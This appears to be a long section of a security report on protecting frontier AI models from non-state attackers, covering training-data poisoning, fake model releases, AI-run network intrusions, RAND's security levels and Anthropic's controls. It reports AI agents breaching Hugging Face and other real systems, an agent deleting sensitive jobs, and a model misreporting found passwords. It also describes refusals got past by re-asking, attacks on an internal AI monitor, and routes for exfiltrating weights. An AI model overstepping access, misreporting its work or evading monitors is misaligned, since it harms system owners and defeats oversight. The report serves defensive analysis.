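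A far more ambitious attack in May 2026 used a fake OpenAI model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a near-perfect copy of the page for a real OpenAI release, except that it told users to run a program that came with the model. While the program displayed fake training output, a function named to look like an integrity check fetched the attackers' commands. On Windows, these commands installed software that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for other machines.

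The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The attackers almost certainly inflated this figure, so the number of real victims is unknown. Of the 667 accounts that "liked" the page, 657 had names typical of automatic generation. HiddenLayer found six other fake or altered models that fetched commands from the same address.

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, as Yadav (2026) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*. Someone with enough control over a model library like Hugging Face could replace a genuine model with a tampered one, which users would then download from the genuine model's page.

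### What the federal guidance recommends

The most relevant federal advice is in the 2025 data-security sheet and in NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). Private developers don't have to follow either. The sheet is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of essential services. The NIST publication is also for companies that build models, and it recommends confirming the integrity of training data before using it, a practice missing from NIST's general software guidance.

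In March 2026 the NSA also joined the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and others in issuing guidance on AI supply chains. It advises organisations to keep a plan for responding to supply-chain incidents and is meant to be read alongside more general guidance, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

Both the sheet and the NIST publication recommend cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the people who compile a list of web links record a hash of each page, a developer can later discard any page that has changed. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards pages that changed for innocent reasons. It does not catch a page that was already malicious when its hash was recorded. The agencies admit that ordinary web crawls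 have no trusted original to take a hash from.

Hashes also help protect software. A developer who accepts only a version with a known hash won't automatically receive a malicious update. But if the hash is posted on the same website as the file, an intruder who controls the site can replace both.

A digital signature solves this problem by showing who approved a file. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An intruder at Hugging Face couldn't forge a developer's signature without the developer's secret key. Signatures would also have exposed the fake OpenAI model, provided that OpenAI signed its releases and users checked them. Signatures are much less useful when an attacker takes over the publisher. If the official release system signs whatever staff upload, it will also sign malware uploaded from a stolen staff account.

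Provenance records show where data, software and models came from and who changed them. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping these records in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. This makes it harder for an insider to change training data secretly, and helps a developer find everything that came from a source it no longer trusts. The ledger can't show that a source was honest. Booth and colleagues concede that it isn't always possible to establish where data came from, and advise developers to record which data has no known origin. That may be a large part of the data for a model trained on the open web.

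Dataset checks are the only one of these measures that examines what the text says. The recommended methods, which include filtering, removing duplicates and looking for statistical oddities, should catch gibberish and crude repetition but will often miss plausible prose like that in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A developer can discard many harmless documents without much loss, so false alarms matter less here than in most security work. The harder problem is that an attacker can respond by planting more poisoned documents. If 250 are enough for an attack and a filter removes 90% of those planted, the attacker needs to plant 2,500.

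*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text as a defence. Rewriting should remove odd strings, but a faithful rewrite might keep a harmful rule that the original text stated as fact.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Pages or files that change after someone records the hash | Material that was harmful from the start |
| Digital signature | Impostors, and changes at a hacked download site | Releases through a hijacked official account or with a stolen key |
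| Provenance record | Hidden changes to data; speeds up the clean-up after an attack | Poison from a trusted or unknown source |
| Dataset checks | Gibberish, duplicates and other obvious anomalies | Harmful rules in ordinary prose |
| Malware scans and safer file formats | Program code hidden in a model file | Backdoors in the weights |

Two pieces of advice in the data-security sheet are outdated. The agencies suggest adding clean training data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 20 times more clean data didn't help, although training on clean data after the poisoning weakened one backdoor. The sheet also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as natural drift, but a well-made backdoor causes neither kind of change until someone uses the trigger.

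NIST gives safer file formats its lowest priority. That looks too low after the pickle attacks, though safer formats wouldn't have helped people who ran the fake OpenAI model's program themselves. NIST's advice to keep training data for later investigation and to decide in advance when to withdraw a model is more useful. Restoring last week's copy doesn't help if attackers poisoned the data months earlier, so the developer may have to retrain from an older version or start again.

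The agencies acknowledge that these defences have limits, calling the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it, but a company building a large language model can hardly do without it. Hu and colleagues think it more practical to watch what the finished agent does. A developer can run it in an isolated environment, limit its permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures could stop the attacker's script whatever the trigger, but the NIST publication doesn't cover them because it excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems.

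## How much does AI help small groups of attackers?

AI now lets a small group do some of the work of a large one, mainly in ordinary hacking. In a British test published in December 2026, an OpenAI model took over a simulated company network without human help, at a typical cost of $168. Criminals have used AI to attack faster and reach more victims, though people still choose the targets. Companies defended against today's criminal gangs may soon face many more attackers with the same abilities.

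### The UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation company networks and has AI models attack them. One of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines to attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network was small and weakly defended.

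AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders didn't plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in during every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

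| Model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviors AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

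Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that three conditions favoured the attacker: no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.

The lack of defenders probably matters most, because the model could work for 15 hours without having to avoid detection. The head start matters less if the attacker is an insider or has a contractor's login, and so also starts with some access. An ordinary customer can't switch off the safeguards, but OpenAI can, and so could anyone who stole the weights and retrained the model.

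The results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, are more mixed. Irregular had models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and, oddly, 39% of the hard ones, at least double GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### The models criminals can get

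Most criminals can't use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, so what they can do with cheaper or less protected models matters more for now. RAND has tested how much such models help beginners. In the first test, people had up to eight hours to work on hacking exercises with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises. In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a publicly available agent, with simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. A person had to step in only when a program got stuck.

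The exercises had no defenders either, but they suggest that the change from chatbots to agents mattered a great deal. With a chatbot, a beginner still has to understand the advice, type the commands and work out what went wrong, all of which an agent does itself.

No one can ban attackers from using an open-weight model the way Anthropic can ban customers who misuse Claude Code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, but it was nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models was six to ten months. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking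 again.

If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. It could take longer if open-weight developers can't match the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards, and AISI doesn't know whether they can. American limits on chips and distillation may also slow the Chinese developers.

Some open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly worse at attacking networks, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be about 97% (1 − 0.95⁷¹).

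Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that this approach has recently become practical. Albert Ziegler of the security-testing company XBOW told Johnson that six months earlier, an open-source model would have got lost on a long, complex attack. Now a cheaper model with more time can overtake a frontier model. However, repetition doesn't help with a step the model can't do at all, and every extra run gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

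### What attackers have done with AI

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations. The criminal directed the campaign and gave Claude its instructions. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped decide which files to steal and suggested ransoms, some above $500,000. This is close to one person doing a team's work, although the account comes from the company that makes Claude.

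Later that year Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. Claude mapped the targets' networks, exploited flaws, moved between machines and analysed what it found, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. Anthropic believed that the group worked for the Chinese state and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose about 30 targets and approved the main steps. Only a few attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. The group mostly used ordinary hacking tools, so a criminal gang could have organised something similar.

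In 2026, a tool for this kind of attack became available as a free download. The tool, ARTEX, connects a language model of the user's choice to hacking software. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, published it in the summer and removed it in October, after criminals and states had begun to use it. By then others had copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after Li withdrew the program. Some of the pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

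According to the FBI's alert on ARTEX, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), people with minimal technical expertise can use it to attack several targets at once. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack went through ConnectWise, a backup services vendor, and led to attempted sign-ins on more than 2,250 systems belonging to or connected to its customers.

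Hackers also reportedly used ARTEX in an October attack that disrupted the European Commission's payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission knew of no ransom demand, and no one has publicly identified the attackers, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*.

Official accounts agree that such tools make attacks faster and more numerous but no more sophisticated. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, in which attackers used familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses. CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The NCSC has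 seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and links it to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI found that ARTEX and similar tools automate everything from scouting a network to stealing data, while people choose the targets and supervise.

The NCSC also considers the current tools easy to detect, and *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes their users as giving up stealth for speed. The tools are therefore poorly suited to slowly stealing model weights past an egress limit, but much better suited to stealing access keys. The NCSC warns that an attacker using AI can find a forgotten key in minutes. The LiteLLM master key that staff forgot to cancel in May went unused until October, and an automated search might well have found it sooner. Official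 assessments may be skewed, because investigators are less likely to notice attackers who use AI quietly.

AI companies' own models, not just those used by hackers, have broken into systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, with no state behind them, and models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

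### Does RAND's scale still work?

RAND's scale sorts attackers largely by staff, time and money, and AI disrupts this by letting them buy labour very cheaply. Based on the median cost and time on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $11 an hour to run.

For each level, the table compares the hours of human work in RAND's definition with the hours of work by GPT-6.2 Astra that the level's whole budget would buy. The calculations use four for "several" and 2,000 hours for a working year.

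| Level | Hours of human work | Hours of AI work the budget would buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 (amateur) | 32 | 92 |
| OC2 (lone professional) | 160 | 920 |
| OC3 (crime syndicate) | 6,700 | 92,000 |
| OC4 (many state-backed groups) | 200,000 | 920,000 |

If an hour of the model's work is worth an hour of a skilled hacker's, attackers at every level gain a great deal of labour, but none can buy as much as the next level up has. This result depends heavily on how many human hours a model hour is worth. If it is worth 2.2, an amateur can match a lone professional's labour and a syndicate can match OC4's. A lone professional would need each model hour to be worth about seven human hours to match a syndicate. The price of the model's work is also falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra did.

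Attackers used to find skill harder to buy than labour. At RAND's 2024 prices, even the cheapest zero-day (a previously unknown software flaw) would use up a lone professional's whole budget. Irregular's results suggest that a model can now find some zero-days, so a poorer attacker may not need to buy one.

But much of a syndicate's advantage lies outside hacking. In RAND's scores, amateurs were already only one point behind syndicates at running unauthorised code, but two or three points behind at getting physical access, working through people and attacking suppliers. AI can help with attacks on suppliers, as the ConnectWise case suggests, and write a convincing message to an employee, but it can't plant a device in an office, hand over a bribe or give a gang a state's legal powers.

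AI is therefore narrowing the gap between amateurs and syndicates more than the gap between syndicates and states. Companies can no longer assume that a lone attacker lacks skill, and should worry more about how much access the attacker starts with. Disgruntled employees who can't hack may gain the most from AI, because they already have access.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, AI agents searched 15 open-source software projects and found 21 flaws when they worked separately and 266 as a team that shared information. AISI also used frontier models to check a test copy of its research platform for two weeks, and it fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

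Software makers are fixing flaws at a record pace. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system that most servers run, fixed more than a thousand in one month, and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. As of early November, experts hadn't seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements may not conflict, since attackers could be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

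A fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates, The Record reported. Installing urgent updates may be awkward for AI companies, because they can have to stop the machines that train or serve a model to do it.

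The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to act alone. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses a few hundred dollars at most and can try again. A company could lose far more if its defensive agent wrongly shuts down a training run, so it will want a person to approve the decision. That approval takes time, and some intruders need less than three hours.

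Frontier developers are better placed than most defenders because they can use their own strongest models months before criminals have anything comparable, and they employ people who know how to use those models well. Their smaller suppliers often have neither advantage, and an attacker with a cheap agent can try to breach hundreds of them at once.

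## What security would stop non-state attackers?

RAND designed the third of its five security levels, SL3, to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Stealing a model's weights from a company that met SL3 would be very hard, because few people could copy them and most staff could take only a little data off the machines that hold them. Research ideas would be less safe. Most SL3 controls would also have done nothing to stop the strangers who used Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic promises to protect its weights from criminal groups, though not from sophisticated insiders, but there is little independent evidence of how well it does so.

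### The five security levels

In its 2024 report, RAND matched each level of attacker with a level of defence that would probably stop it. It listed the minimum measures for each level of defence with help from the experts it interviewed, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A second login check besides the password; software updates within about two weeks; a record of who opened the weights |
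| SL2 | Lone professionals and opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys; testing by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few copies of the weights; few people with access; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by state-backed groups (OC4) | Limits built into hardware; physically separate storage; four independent layers |
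| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5) | Storage cut off from all networks; armed guards; eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Nobody can currently reach SL5, and RAND expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The lists are a guide for security teams, not a standard a company can be certified against.

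The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The experts disagreed more about SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to another server, but at SL3 the company keeps them in a few centrally managed places. Anyone who needs a full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive. Keeping the weights in few places removes the forgotten backups and leftover research copies that let an attacker avoid the main defences. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from one poorly guarded copy, however well the company protects the rest.

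Fewer people also have access to the weights, which leaves criminals fewer people to bribe, threaten or trick. In RAND's example, up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

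SL3 also bars outside services from having the weights. Under a strict reading, this rule would have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, but only by stopping Meta and Mistral from sharing those models with researchers and customers.

### Working with weights without taking them

RAND suggests three ways to let researchers work with the weights while preventing even trusted ones from taking them. First, researchers can use only functions that the security team has checked. Safe functions are harder to design than they look, since even one that returns a single weight per call would let a thief collect the weights by calling it a trillion times. Second, researchers can run any code they like on a protected server that limits how much data it sends back. Third, they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. The isolated room also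 stops a thief from using a portable drive, which limiting the server's output can't do.

How well a capped server works depends on how much output it allows. RAND suggests limiting output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But it also suggests giving each researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 quotas. A single researcher who used the full quota every month would take out 12 gigabytes a year, which is already over the 10-gigabyte limit.

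The table shows how long a theft would take under these quotas. The second column assumes the thief first compresses the file to 144 gigabytes, which Brown and colleagues' results suggest may be possible.

| Quotas the thief controls | Original file (1 terabyte) | Compressed file (144 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 8 years | 14 months |
| 50 | 20 months | Under 3 months |

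A dishonest researcher working alone would fail, but an intruder with many stolen logins might finish copying the model while it was still valuable. With a firm 10-gigabyte limit on everyone's combined output, stealing even a compressed model would take 14 years. RAND advised companies to assume that a thief could compress the file to a tenth of its size or less. Its experts argued heatedly about output limits in general. Some considered them inexpensive and extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

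These limits don't cover the public service, where a thief could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. To counter this, SL3 relies on limits on how fast each customer can use the model and monitoring for unusual traffic, including patterns spread over many accounts.

### Approvals, staff and testing

A thief who can't read the weights may try to change the software that protects them. At SL3, at least two people must approve any such change, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this rule. LiteLLM had a similar rule in October 2026, but its attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. Two-person approval works less well against an outsider with several people's credentials than against one dishonest employee. SL3 therefore also requires security staff to review any sensitive action before it is taken.

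The insider-threat programme deals with bribery, extortion, resentment and planted job candidates. The company checks every employee's background and rescreens those with sensitive access every six months. It tells staff that it monitors use of the weights, and trains them to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed anything.

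An outside team then tries to steal the weights. RAND wants this team to have plenty of money, a record of finding serious flaws, the system's design and code, and an employee's login so that it can act as an insider. Testing shows which of the other measures don't work, though it blocks no attack itself. Experts still haven't agreed on what makes a good test. Those consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked writing a definition second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, although some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such tests.

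Physical protection at SL3 is fairly conventional. The machines that hold the weights are used for nothing else, and anyone approaching them has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards check for intruders about every hour, and someone searches for planted devices about once a month. Computers accept only USB devices that the company has approved. These rules are meant to stop burglars, people posing as cleaners, and employees with portable drives.

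SL3 also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the AI company itself. This rule would have covered Mercor, and probably LiteLLM. It may be the hardest SL3 requirement to meet, because a start-up supplier can't easily afford the security of a company many times its size.

### Why SL4 costs so much more

A company at SL3 relies largely on software to enforce its rules. At SL4, it assumes attackers have many zero-days, so it enforces the most important ones in hardware. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines, behind specialised chips that can do little except pass requests in and answers out. Low-capacity cables limit how much data can leave.

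RAND suggests that data equal to no more than about 5% of the weights' size should leave each protected site per year. For a 1-terabyte model, this is 137 megabytes a day. A data centre running models often handles more than a thousand times as much, according to Rinberg and colleagues' figures. A company that served the public under this limit would have to spread its service over a great many sites or accept a much looser limit. RAND says the 5% figure needs more research.

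SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that runs approved code. An intruder who took over the rest of the machine would see only encrypted weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 were immature and didn't protect against tampering with the chip itself. In 2026, the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked deploying confidential computing as the fourth-highest priority and developing a tamper-proof device to hold weights as the eighth.

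Much of the extra cost comes from slower work. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail SL4's security review because it depends on so many other packages, so the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own. The security team can overrule researchers and product managers, and staff have to leave their phones outside. The number of security staff matters less, because SL4 calls for about 100, while SL3 already asks for 5% of the workforce, which is more than 100 at any company with over 2,000 employees.

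Experts disagreed much more about SL4 than about SL3. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A company worried only about criminals can skip most of SL4, but one inexpensive measure is worth adopting: changes to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder with several stolen logins can't propose and approve one overnight. If AI makes zero-days easier for criminals to find, more of SL4 will become relevant to stopping them.

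### Protecting ideas

Egress limits do little to protect research ideas. In one of RAND's examples, a protected server is allowed to send out up to 400 kilobytes an hour. That is a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights but enough for about 65,000 words of plain text.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five levels of attacker. A company must first protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the ideas behind them. It must then add measures to protect the ideas themselves. The two levels can differ, so a company might choose level 4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

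ISL1 and ISL2 are again mostly good practice. ISL3, the level meant to protect against syndicates and insiders, adds formal labels for sensitive information, an insider-threat programme, a network divided into separate parts, and checks on suppliers. From ISL2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and each computer access to only some of the information. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 would probably have learned less if employees had discussed their projects in separate groups.

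A company can count and monitor the copies of its model weights, but an idea exists in code, notes, chat messages and the memories of everyone who has worked on it, and it spreads whenever someone explains it. The participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for every level of attacker, including amateurs. Compartmentalisation at least limits what any one person can give away.

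Limiting what teams share with each other can make research worse, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers would work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to hurt productivity more than the matching levels for model weights would, because the restrictions affect so much of the working day. ISL3 seems a more realistic target for a company concerned with non-state attackers, since it can probably fit into normal corporate life.

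### Would SL3 have stopped the Mythos access?

In August 2026, Anthropic gave its own account of what appears to be the incident Bloomberg reported in April. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's risk report, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. In Bloomberg's version, outsiders used one contractor's login and guessed the model's web address. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same event.

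Most of SL3 would have made no difference to the incident, because limits on copying, weight access and outgoing data don't control who can ask a model questions. RAND's study explicitly excludes misuse of legitimate access. The controls on weights may have kept the incident from becoming worse, although nothing suggests that the group tried to take the weights.

The supplier rule is the most relevant SL3 measure. If Anthropic had required the data-collection platform to be as secure as its own systems, someone might have found the flaw before the group did. SL3 also requires people to renew their access to the weights regularly, and applying the same rule to model access might have shortened the group's two weeks of access. Monitoring would have been less reliable, because the group reportedly stuck to harmless tasks to avoid notice.

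The simplest remedy, giving each user only the access they need, is part of SL1. The key should never have worked for Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model, unless the labelling work required it. A company could spend heavily on protecting its weights and still make this mistake.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic is a useful test case because it has promised protection against non-state attackers in particular. Its 2025 policy required a model's weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" once the model became sufficiently dangerous. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level", and it is different from SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic introduced the protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, and warned that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

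In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. But Anthropic doesn't commit to following this recommendation if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

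According to the commentary on the August report, the ASL-3 protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine new zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop the excluded attackers. Excluding sophisticated insiders is an important difference from SL3, which treats insiders as one of its main threats.

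Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. The table compares them with the nearest measures in RAND's lists, though the match is only rough.

| Anthropic's control | Nearest measure in RAND's lists |
| --- | --- |
| Physical security keys | Security keys for sensitive access (SL2) |
| Blocking powerful operations from unapproved network locations | Access only through the internal network (SL2) |
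| Approval by two people for access to weights | Approval by several people (SL3) |
| Hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts | No permanent access (SL3) |
| Approved devices only | Security checks on every device (SL3) |
| Limits on where cloud storage can be | Few, centrally managed copies (SL3) |
| Separate network segments | Dedicated machines and networks (SL3) |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Automatic detection of anomalies (SL3) |
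| Egress limits | Output limits (SL3 for some connections, SL4 for all) |
| Only approved programs can run | Strict list of approved programs (SL4) |

The list doesn't mention a limit on the number of people with access, interfaces that prevent copying, an insider-threat programme, outside testing or standards for suppliers. Anthropic may use all of these measures without listing them. It also removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public report without identifying the six, so readers can't tell which controls have known weaknesses.

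Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and attackers are gaining abilities faster than defenders. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive to attackers as Anthropic makes distillation and anonymous access more difficult.

### Does it keep the promise?

Outsiders have published very little that would answer this question. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the danger of models misbehaving, not theft. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

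Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic. According to the blog commentary, the employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Separately, an Anthropic employee's AI agent deleted many jobs on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't recording that employee's use of AI and found out only because the jobs disappeared. A thief who copied files would leave no such clue, though Anthropic may monitor access to its weights more closely than its employees' use of AI.

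There is more evidence of weakness among suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to models through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and that outside vendors vetted them instead of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Neither the vetting arrangement nor the incidents involved stolen weights, but both make it doubtful that Anthropic's suppliers meet the SL3 requirement.

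In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic has added important controls since then. The public evidence suggests it is probably close to SL3 against outside gangs but short of it against threats from insiders and suppliers. This judgement depends mostly on what Anthropic has chosen to publish.

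Better evidence may come from outside evaluators. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had given METR and two others "employee-like access" to its models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Unless Anthropic vets these evaluators as carefully as its own staff, they will also add to its insider risk. There are still no agreed methods for auditing AI companies' security, and the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked developing them seventh in importance.

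### What security costs

SL3 requires money and staff, but its restrictions on research may be a bigger burden. Many tools that researchers use to debug a model or study its inner workings require full access to the weights, and RAND notes that such tools would break SL3's rules. Safety researchers depend heavily on them. They could work in an isolated room, but this costs more and is hard to provide for a large team.

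Delays are also expensive. Johnson reports that Anthropic put off releasing its latest model by six weeks and restricted its use by employees while it improved safeguards. Those safeguards were mainly for preventing misuse and monitoring the model, not for protecting weights, but a delay for security would also lose the company sales and leave its engineers without their best tool.

Ladish guessed in a talk that SL5 would cost an AI company about a third of its budget. Ladish also suggested that companies' own interests might be enough to get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. If so, companies have much more commercial reason to defend against criminals than against the strongest states. But that commercial reason doesn't reflect the full value of security, because a company that loses a dangerous model bears only part of the harm.

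### Do open-weight models make secrecy pointless?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of them. Critics of expensive security can extend this argument to secret models. If anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later, security delays attackers by only those few months. According to the blog commentary, the open-weight GLM 5.3 is already as capable as the restricted Mythos 5, but the commentary gives no test results. The previous version, GLM-5.2, was still nearly seven months behind on AISI's simulated networks.

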